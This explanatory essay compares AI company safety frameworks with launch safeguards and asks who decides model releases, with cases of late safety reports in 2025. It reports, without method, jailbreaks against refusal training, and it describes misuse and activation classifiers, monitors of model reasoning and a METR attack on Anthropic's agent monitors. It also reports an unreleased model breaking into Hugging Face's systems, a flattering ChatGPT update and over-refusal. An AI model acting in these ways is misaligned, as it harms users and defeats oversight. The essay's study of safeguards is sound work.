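# Product safeguards, published safety policies and AI release decisions

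## Safety policies, product safeguards and who decides on a release

To limit the dangers of their models, the companies that build the most capable AI publish safety frameworks, which are standing policies that list the dangerous abilities they test for and commit them to what they will do when a model has one. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The companies also build protections into each product, and decide at each launch what a model should refuse, who may use it and how closely to monitor those users. It is an open question whether the frameworks or the product protections determine what is released, when, and to whom.

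A company's safety policy and its product safeguards can support different release decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to halt further development of a model with the most dangerous level of hacking ability until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. A model might reach that level when the launch team already has a plan for going ahead, with filters, account checks and a restricted first group of users. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive names, must then decide whether the plan satisfies the policy or the policy needs changing. This became a practical question in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the company's first model at that level.

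### From a capability threshold to a recommendation

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, written down in advance, that triggers required safeguards. To set one, a company picks a harm it wants to prevent and works out what a model would have to be able to do to cause it. OpenAI focuses on severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks an ability closely only if the ability can be measured and could plausibly lead to harm that is severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm is new if nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. Three abilities met these criteria in April 2025. Persuasion did not, and under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI addresses it through rules on political use and investigations of misuse.

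For each of the three tracked categories OpenAI defines two thresholds, High and Critical.

| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to laboratory tools, completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without a human |
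| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice | Finds and builds working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without a human, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, measured against 2024 | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

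OpenAI's High level covers abilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm in existing ways, and the company commits to having safeguards in place before it deploys such a model. The Critical level covers abilities that create unprecedented ways to cause severe harm, and it requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

The requirements that follow a High finding vary by category. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI must secure the model against theft and protect it against misuse before outside release. For cybersecurity, it must also guard against misalignment, in which the model itself acts against its developers' intentions, before any large-scale internal deployment (use by the company's own staff and systems). For self-improvement, the only requirement is security. OpenAI listed no safeguards for the Critical level and instead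 committed, in each category, to halt until it had worked them out. In April 2025 it wrote that it had no model at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before it did.

The framework applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, to major AI agents that only its own staff will use, and to changes in an existing product that would make the earlier safety reports out of date, such as letting customers retrain the model. Each model first goes through automated tests, and for each test OpenAI sets in advance a score that indicates the model may have crossed a capability threshold. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools, since a determined attacker would try to get the same performance out of it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because later techniques may draw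 out more.

Staff compile the scores into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper study, which might involve outside evaluators, laboratory work or red-teaming (deliberate attempts by experts to make a system fail). OpenAI describes the finding as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including doubts about the tests, so a score alone does not decide it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document written for regulators, describes cases in which the company treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. The group could also decide, after further study, that a high-scoring model had stayed below the threshold.

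Once the group finds that a model has crossed a threshold, it reviews the Safeguards Report. The report lists each way the planned deployment could cause severe harm, the safeguard meant to prevent it, the evidence that the safeguard works, and the risk that remains. For misuse, OpenAI can make one or more of three claims: that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitors will stop those who do before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or that the people with access will not use the model that way. For a misaligned model, it can argue, for instance, that the model cannot carry out long tasks alone or that it lacks the permissions to do damage. The group then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards too weak and proposes stronger ones or different conditions of release.

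OpenAI requires the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but does not quantify that standard. Staff set a target for each safeguard as a deployment comes up, and the framework's appendix lists possible safeguards explicitly as examples. The company can also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

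### What the launch team builds

A product safeguard is a protection that works inside the released product. OpenAI uses several, so that someone who gets past one meets another.

Refusal training is the safeguard built into the model itself. OpenAI trains its models to refuse prohibited requests for help with hacking or biology, and users try to get around this with jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise or reframe a forbidden request. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still did not end in a refusal, and an attacker can try many times.

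The second layer is the misuse classifier, a separate model that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, for the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI screens answers while the model is still producing them and can hold a high-risk request until a more capable model has reviewed it. OpenAI also runs activation classifiers, which examine the model's internal numerical state, either alongside its text or instead of it. Such checks are expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one monitoring system of this kind, which samples every token (the fragments of text a model works in) and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, adds roughly 20% to the computing bill.

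OpenAI looks for patterns of misuse across accounts, partly to tell criminals from security researchers, whose individual questions can look identical. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that the company rates as higher risk. With Astra, OpenAI also began to monitor how the model itself behaves when customers use it. Classifiers check its reasoning and actions for unauthorized behaviour and can stop a task midway. A ChatGPT user may then be asked to review the action and decide whether to continue, while a task running through the API, the interface for other companies' software, ends.

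The remaining safeguards limit who gets the model and when. An access tier is a group of users who receive a model, or a less restricted version of it, after meeting set conditions. For advanced cybersecurity work with Astra, OpenAI planned to start with a small group of testers and then widen access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. In a staged release, a developer makes a model available to more users over time. GPT-5.6 went first to a small group of trusted partners in a limited preview. General availability, meaning release to any paying or registered user, was to follow some weeks later.

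All these layers also affect people with legitimate purposes. Before the Astra launch, OpenAI warned that its checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including some with no evident connection to cybersecurity. It expected more disruption at first than it ultimately wanted, and planned to keep adjusting the settings after release. The Preparedness Framework requires a new review when such an adjustment is significant enough that the existing reports no longer reasonably apply, which is again a matter of judgement.

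Almost every tool the launch team uses also appears in the framework's appendix as possible evidence for a Safeguards Report. Jailbreak tests can support the claim that users cannot extract dangerous help. Classifiers and account bans can support the claim about monitoring, and identity checks and gradual release can support the claim about trustworthy users. The report therefore connects the policy to the product work. The framework sets the questions the launch team must answer, but how good the answers must be becomes clear only in the launch review, the internal step where a company decides whether it may release a given model and on what conditions.

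### Who recommends, who decides, who oversees

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on deployment, the company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee provides oversight. Leadership is the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. They may accept any remaining risk and may decide without the group's participation. OpenAI explicitly says the group has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms that leadership can renew.

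The board's Safety and Security Committee can observe the process, review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision when it thinks this is necessary. However, OpenAI's framework does not require the board's approval before a launch. Staff may request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, and may report suspected violations. OpenAI uses outside evaluators when it decides that a deployment warrants them and suitable ones are available.

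The versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied during 2025 gave release decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. They had to share each decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect directors. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework left approval to corporate governance bodies and listed several internal councils as examples, including the AGI Safety Council. The roles of named individuals are clearest at Anthropic and OpenAI. None of the three companies' frameworks gave an outsider a veto over a release.

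OpenAI's arrangement may be changing. On 18 August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin reports that, according to OpenAI, most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day as the announcement, names the two events behind the decision. OpenAI had early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical cyber threshold, and separately, during a test, an unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

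OpenAI does not seem to have published an updated framework by mid-November. On 1 September it was still judging Astra by the Critical definition of April 2025, and the posts on its *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November include no replacement. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI had a Critical model before it had the updated framework it had expected to write first.

OpenAI's practice has changed since its April 2025 framework. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which the company published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model may move from research to internal deployment, and another before public release. It says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations, whereas under the April 2025 framework the group was to review every deployment in scope. The newer wording could be a loose summary or a real reduction in the group's role, and it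 is hard to tell which without a revised framework.

### Four kinds of document

Disputes over releases involve four kinds of published or semi-published document, which people often confuse. One of these, the safety framework, predates the model in question and covers many models. OpenAI has committed to reviewing its framework at least once a year.

A compliance framework is a document that a company writes to meet a law's requirement for a published safety framework. OpenAI issued one, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May 2026 to cover California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which attach legal duties to what a company publishes. Its bar for harm is far lower than in OpenAI's voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, and it includes risks of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.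 It also covers harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion risks that OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. Other parts of the two documents are nearly the same. The new framework's second and third tiers for cyberattacks repeat the substance of the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels, and OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework's appendix for details of who decides on deployment. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach when announcing the new document, so rewriting the older one is likely to require changes to the new one too.

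In a system card, which some companies call a model card, a company reports the tests it ran on one model, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. Companies usually publish the card on launch day, after deciding to release the model. OpenAI prepares its Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report before the decision but keeps them internal, and it may redact or summarize the findings it publishes. Readers of the card therefore learn the company's reasons after the decision and see only the underlying evidence the company chose to include.

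A safety case is a structured written argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated use, and its author must finish it before that use begins. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework required one before any model that had reached one of the framework's thresholds could become generally available. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September 2026, would apply the idea earlier, during training. It proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. For now OpenAI calls this an aspiration, and it concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings complexity that engineers in those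 industries do not face.

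## The arguments for each approach, and what evidence would tell them apart

OpenAI's leadership settles any conflict between the company's safety framework and a launch plan. People who study such decisions disagree about which should take priority, and some think the company should not be the one to decide.

### Safeguards built for the launch

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay for the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that the same model output can be harmless or dangerous, depending on who uses it and for what. A phishing email is an ordinary message with a deadline and a link. The malicious part is the linked web page, which the model has no access to, so a developer could only stop its model from writing phishing emails by stopping it from writing emails. Similarly, most of what an attacker would ask about in biology is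 general laboratory work, so a model could only be guaranteed never to help if it refused all bioengineering requests.

On this view, a capability test leaves out much of what determines the danger, such as who has access to the model and who monitors its use. A company that monitors accounts has more evidence to work with. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that one account may contain hundreds of requests, that human analysts can study them patiently, and that an actual attack can serve as evidence of intent. The prospect of suspension or prosecution may also deter some people from misuse. However, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that developers had published too little for anyone to know how well such monitoring works.

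Developers can red-team launch safeguards directly and fix what fails before customers use the product. They can also fit the safeguards to the product. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, which Partnership on AI developed with companies, academics and civil society groups, gives recommendations for the combination a developer selects from three types of model and four types of release. The type of release matters because a developer can monitor users and cut them off if it keeps the model on its own servers, but it cannot withdraw the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once it has published them.

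Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, made this argument about how the company is organized when it moved its safety teams under a research executive. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* quotes him as wanting safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". A team in that position can influence a product sooner but may find it harder to object to that product.

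Narayanan and Kapoor only partly support the position of a company's launch team. They want most defences to be further downstream, in tools that other organizations run, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They also want outsiders to lead the red-teaming, because a developer has an incentive not to look too hard. If it built a powerful hacking system around its own model, it might discover a danger it couldn't prevent, and would then have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, accepts many of their points but argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it. Narayanan and Kapoor's judgement that open models added little risk in finding software vulnerabilities also dates from 2024, well before OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity.

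A bigger problem is that product safeguards take effect only once there is a product. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that the risks begin during development, when someone could steal a model or it could escape its developers' control. Korzekwa had already complained in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (2023) that many policy proposals didn't address the technical and strategic realities of creating powerful AI safely. Account checks and access tiers for customers could not have stopped OpenAI's unreleased model from breaking into Hugging Face's systems.

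### Conditions written in advance

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Holden Karnofsky argues for policies built on capability thresholds, with a promise to delay any model whose protections are not ready. He helped develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluations, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025.

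His main example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The condition applies if the model would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The company could then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such help, and store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A company that could not meet both requirements should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

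Much of the appeal is that the company makes its promise before it has a finished model, a launch date and customers waiting, when keeping it would require giving up little. People who disagree about how soon the danger will come can still accept the same condition, because those who think it is far off expect the condition to require little more than testing. Staff also learn what they need to build and roughly by when. This matters because strong protections can take years to develop, and a team that starts work in the month of the launch may have nothing adequate. The condition also applies to every model, including those that nobody on the launch team is worried about.

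Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) calls this effect an "internal forcing function". In a post of the same title, which gives his personal views, Karnofsky explains that the promise need not be unbreakable for the effect to work, because companies try to avoid the embarrassment of falling short of a standard they have publicly associated with safety.

Karnofsky's best example is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks aimed at chemical and biological weapons. He believes the company would not have reached its present level of protection without something very much like its policy. Researchers gave priority to better misuse classifiers largely because of the policy. Other teams had to put the classifiers into production systems, keep their running costs low, handle complaints about wrongly blocked requests, decide on requests for exemptions, and make sure that partners selling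 the model elsewhere ran the same checks. Many of those people had other priorities, and the published goal gave them a common reason to cooperate. Later, when someone proposed weakening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update to the company's safeguards report.

Karnofsky's testimony is valuable because he saw the decisions, but he designed much of the system he is praising, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done if it had never had the policy. He is also unsure whether the jailbreak defences were worth all the effort they received.

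A standing policy also gives outsiders something to hold the company to. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of the post, one critic recalls Anthropic employees telling him that the policy, unlike any vague assurances about not advancing AI capabilities, was an explicit commitment that he should hold the company accountable for.

These conditions are hard to write because companies have to write them for models that do not exist yet. Anthropic defined its early levels of protection in detail and left the later ones largely undefined. Karnofsky writes that people came to understand the later levels as requiring protection against theft by state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development or nearly pausing it.

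Declaring that a model had crossed one of those thresholds could therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. This is a problem because a strict consequence is only useful if the people who decide whether it applies can be honest. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed the thresholds, although he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, describes the same problem as a perverse incentive that could lead to a misleading picture of the risk.

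The evidence may also remain unclear for a long time. Anthropic turned on stricter protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, Karnofsky thought there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He had once imagined a single threshold that would be reached early enough to prevent serious danger and late enough to persuade governments to act, but he no longer does.

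Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite, which Karnofsky led, separates what the whole industry should do from what Anthropic itself plans to do. The company publishes reports on the risk of its models and a roadmap of safety goals, but it does not promise to delay models until it meets those goals. Karnofsky hopes that embarrassment, annoyed managers and performance reviews will still get the work done. He does not believe that any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. He therefore now defends standing policies mainly for what they get people to build, and much less for their ability to stop a launch.

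### Authority outside the company

Karnofsky never thought voluntary policies would be enough. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, he warned against expecting them to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. Dangerous capabilities will become cheaper over time, and more developers will have them, including some that follow no policy. He wanted external auditors and, eventually, regulation stricter than companies would choose for themselves. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* similarly argues that good policies could reduce risk dramatically but cannot replace regulation, because not every company will adopt them.

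Another argument for outside authority is that a company controls its own rules. It can loosen a product safeguard after launch and rewrite its policy before the next launch. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic's rewrite abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky replies that people should judge each change on its merits, and that a bad rule can do harm too. Even if he is right about this change, the company still writes the rule and decides whether to keep it.

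Shakeel Hashim argues that lawmakers need to act much faster. In Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* (2026), he responds to an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who proposed laws requiring transparency first and binding rules later, once there was more evidence. Hashim points out that California passed its transparency law, SB 53, almost three years after ChatGPT launched. Amodei expected powerful AI within one or two years. Since a light transparency law took that long, Hashim sees no reason to expect a stricter one in less than a year.

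Amodei worries that overly prescriptive laws could amount to "safety theater", and laws are hard to undo once passed. Karnofsky says, based on his own policy discussions, that governments will much more readily require things companies already do than things nobody has tried. If he is right, outside authority depends partly on the voluntary work that supporters of outside authority consider inadequate. Rules that don't cover every company may also slow careful companies without restraining reckless ones.

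American courts may already provide some outside authority. Kierans and colleagues argue that these courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, even if the whole industry did less. In their example, from 1932, a tugboat's owner breached the duty of care because the boat had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats did not carry one, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo that was lost. On this reasoning, voluntary standards such as the risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency, can carry legal weight without a new law. A court might treat a company's own published policy the same way, though that goes beyond their argument.

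### Most companies do both

Few companies have to choose between a policy and product safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve published policies. All twelve include safeguards for deployed models, nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. Partnership on AI pays close attention to the type of product, but it also asks developers to define when they should not release a model.

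The dispute is about whether the safety policy or the launch team's judgment takes precedence when they conflict. If the policy does, the company will sometimes hold back a model that the launch team considers ready. Otherwise, the company will interpret the policy generously, amend it or waive it. Launches that everyone agrees on provide no evidence of which takes precedence.

Even a visible restriction is hard to interpret. Suppose a company announces that it is giving a new model only to selected customers because of safety concerns. Its policy may have required this, but the model may also be too expensive to offer widely, or the company may be short of computing capacity. It may want the publicity a limited release can attract, or its lawyers may have had other concerns. The announcement could be the same in every case, and more than one reason could apply.

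A launch that goes ahead on schedule is also ambiguous. The policy may have had no effect, or it may have led people to build the necessary safeguards a year earlier, as Karnofsky says happened with Anthropic's jailbreak defences. A policy that works well this way produces fewer delays. The company may also have avoided finding that the model had crossed a threshold because the finding would have been so costly.

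### Five tests

No single fact about a launch resolves these ambiguities, but five questions help to determine whether a policy constrained the company's decision or the company would have made the same decision without it.

1. **Did the company write the condition before it tested the model?** A company that writes the rule after seeing the results can choose one that the model passes, or one that justifies a restriction it already wanted. The wording needs to be specific as well. A promise to use "appropriate" safeguards leaves nearly everything to be decided at the launch.

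2. **Did the date, the features or the users change?** Something about the release should differ from what the company had planned. This requires knowing the plan, which companies seldom publish. Removing a feature or narrowing the group of users counts as much as a delay.

3. **Did the change cost the company something?** Lost sales, annoyed customers and extra computing bills all count. A delay while the company waits for new chips costs it little, since it could not have served the customers anyway. Commercial reasons can explain a cheap restriction more easily than an expensive one.

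4. **Did the condition stay unedited through the launch?** Updating a policy is normal, and all twelve policies in METR's comparison provide for it. What matters is whether the company loosened the relevant condition when it was about to apply. Looking only at the weeks around a launch can miss this, because a company that expects trouble may change the rule many months before the model arrives.

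5. **Can an outsider check?** Someone who does not depend on the company's account should be able to see the dates, the test results and the reasons. Without that, the answers to the other questions come from the party with the most to gain from them.

The tests are better at detecting policies that stop or change launches than policies that influence earlier work without visibly affecting a launch. An observer looking for the second kind would want planning documents that show staff starting work on a safeguard because of a published condition. Staff time matters here as well, since the company may have spent it on the policy long before the launch.

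### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much difference the tests can make. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer is initially 50% confident that a company's policy is binding, and thinks a delay is 60% likely if it is and 30% likely if it is not.

Suppose a company plans 200 launches, 100 under binding policies and 100 under policies that have no effect, and delays 60 of the first group and 30 of the second. Of the 90 delayed launches, 60 were under a binding policy, so learning of a delay raises an observer's confidence that the policy is binding from 50% to 67%. There is still a one in three chance that the policy has no effect.

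Suppose the observer also learns that the delay was costly and followed a condition written beforehand. Such a delay is 40% likely if the policy binds and 5% likely if it does not. The same 200 launches would then include 40 such delays under binding policies and 5 under non-binding ones. The observer's confidence that the policy binds rises to 40 out of 45, or 89%.

The other two rows in the table follow by subtraction from the same invented figures.

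| What the observer learns | Likelihood if the policy binds | Likelihood if it does not | Confidence afterwards, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company delayed the model | 60% | 30% | 67% |
| The delay was costly and followed a condition written beforehand | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| The delay was cheap, or no earlier condition called for it | 20% | 25% | 44% |
| The company did not delay the model | 40% | 70% | 36% |

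News of a delay raises the observer's confidence, but learning that the delay involved little sacrifice or wasn't based on a condition set earlier slightly lowers it. The observer's final confidence also depends on their starting belief. A sceptic who began at 20% would reach only 33% after hearing of a delay, and 67% after learning that it involved substantial sacrifice and was based on a condition set earlier.

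Multiplying the evidence from several launches as if each were independent would be a mistake. A shortage of computing capacity could delay three models in a row, and the third delay would then add very little new evidence about the policy. The likelihoods are also matters of judgement. Someone who thinks companies often accept large costs for publicity would put the 5% higher, which would weaken the case for a binding policy.

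### Where the evidence could come from

Policy version histories are the easiest evidence to get. They show how a condition was worded when a company began testing a model and whether the company changed the wording before release, but not why. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* indexes the published policies and records when companies issued and updated them. It also names six organizations, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had promised a framework but not published one when METR compiled the list.

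A lawsuit may bring out emails, draft launch plans and messages between executives that people wrote before they knew outsiders would read them. These court exhibits could show the original release date and whether anyone mentioned the policy when that date changed. However, they tend to become available late, and each side selects what helps its case.

Whistleblowers can describe the discussions sooner. Their accounts are most useful when they include documents or when several people independently remember the same thing, since one employee may have seen only part of a decision. Insiders who still support their company can also reveal things that count against it. Karnofsky's admission that he felt pressure to conclude that models were below the thresholds is more persuasive than his praise for the policy, because he had less reason to volunteer it.

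Securities filings could provide evidence about cost. Public companies have to tell investors about important risks and can face legal consequences for misleading them, so their lawyers have a reason to check claims about delays and safeguards. Transformer reported in early 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to go public. But for a company as large as Microsoft or Google's parent, Alphabet, the effect of one delayed model may be too small to appear in the accounts.

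Outside compliance reviews come closest to a direct check, if the reviewers can see confidential material. METR has reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. One METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. These reviews test whether Anthropic's arguments are sound and its protections work. Compliance alone doesn't show that a policy changed a release, because the policy may require very little. To learn that, a reviewer would also need the launch plans from before and after the safety finding.

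## Safety reports and safeguards that came after the launch, 2025 to early 2026

Outsiders checking whether a company followed its safety framework usually start with the system card. In 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a model before publishing its card, or without publishing one at all. Two other failures mainly concerned product behaviour, not reporting. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users, and withdrew it within days. Around January 2026, people used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people, a kind of harm that safety frameworks are not written to prevent.

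### What the companies had promised

Google had promised safety reports three times before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). At the White House in July 2023, Google and other leading developers agreed to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the best existing models. Each report was to describe the safety tests, including tests for dangerous capabilities where it was responsible to disclose them, and the results of deliberate attacks on the model. That October, Google accepted a similar duty under a voluntary code drawn up by the G7 countries.

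The third promise came in May 2024, when sixteen companies, including OpenAI and xAI, signed a common text at an AI summit in Seoul. According to AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to report publicly on what it can do, and to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in the assessment. A company may withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit, but it should still share them with trusted bodies such as its home government.

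Neither the Seoul text nor the White House passages that Nolan and Kahn quote set a publication date. Both apply only to the most capable models, and in practice the company releasing a model decides whether it qualifies. Google's explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro was about when a report was due, while OpenAI's for GPT-4.1 was about which models needed one.

| Model | Launch | What the company published afterwards | Gap |
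|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | A short model card on 16 April | 22 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Details of specific safety evaluations on 28 April | 34 days |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card; a public page of safety test results in May | About a month to the page |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No system card at launch | Still none on 17 July |

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

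*Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025), Google's launch post, calls the model the company's most intelligent and reports its scores in mathematics, science and coding, but does not mention safety testing. Developers and paying subscribers could use the model on launch day. TIME reports that by early April Google had also given it to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions.

On 2 April, a Google spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said that the release was "experimental", meant to collect feedback from a limited rollout, and that Google would publish a model card when it launched the production version. But the rollout was not very limited. Google released the model to every free user, and TIME quotes a Google post from a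 few days earlier saying that the company wanted it in more people's hands "asap".

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), published on 16 April, states that the Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal governance body, reviewed test data and made the release decisions. It lists tests under the Frontier Safety Framework among the work done before release but gives no results from them, so readers could not tell whether the model had come close to a capability threshold. The safety results it gives compare the model with the earlier Gemini 1.5 Pro on ordinary content rules. In automated tests of text answers, for example, the rate of violations was 3.6 percentage points lower. The main safety limitations that Google names are that the model refuses too much and can sound "preachy" when it does.

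Google added a 17-page document on 28 April with details of specific evaluations. According to TIME, it concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. Outsiders would need this information to check the framework, and it came more than a month after the model's public release. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a longer document seems to have followed in late June.

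Critics differed mainly over what the delay implied. Before any card was out, Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* argued that nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had run safety tests. After the short card appeared, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, who suspected that Google "hadn't finished its safety testing" before the release. He thought Google might instead have finished the tests and adopted a new policy of withholding the results until all its users had the model.

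Google consistently said it had tested the model before releasing it, and nothing public contradicts that. If so, it had the results by 25 March and only needed to write them up. It could have published a summary on launch day or delayed the release until the summary was ready. It did neither, which is good evidence that its reporting promises did not affect the launch date. This is much weaker evidence about the safety framework, which Google may have followed in full.

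The "experimental" label could also have affected how the framework applied. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached a capability threshold, Google DeepMind would have needed a safety case before general availability. The company might have argued that an experimental release was not yet general availability, even with hundreds of millions of people using it.

### The British legislators' complaint

On 29 August 2025 a cross-party group of 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. In an open letter published by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, they called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford. Croft compared the release to a car company asking the public to report back when the brakes failed.

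The letter asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, whatever the company calls the release. It also asked Google to commit to a timetable for publishing safety evaluations, and to name the government agencies and independent groups that tested each model and say when they tested it.

The last request concerned the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Google had let the institute test earlier Gemini models, but in April it did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked about this one. Google mentioned outside testers in the 28 April document but did not name them. In August a spokesperson told TIME that the institute and a group of outside experts, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, had received the model. Google acknowledged that it had shared the model with the institute only after the 25 March release. The institute's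 findings therefore could not have influenced the decision to launch.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models "undergo rigorous safety checks", including by the institute. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* argues that Google broke only the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment, but explicitly broke its promise to explain how governments were involved.

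The criticism of Google seems about right. The Seoul text asks companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so Google could have released the model without any and still complied, as long as it said so. Instead, it left a direct question unanswered for months. The director of PauseAI, a campaigning organization, told TIME that the group singled out Google partly because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Other companies had similar gaps. For instance, OpenAI released deep research, its tool for long research tasks, in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later.

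### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

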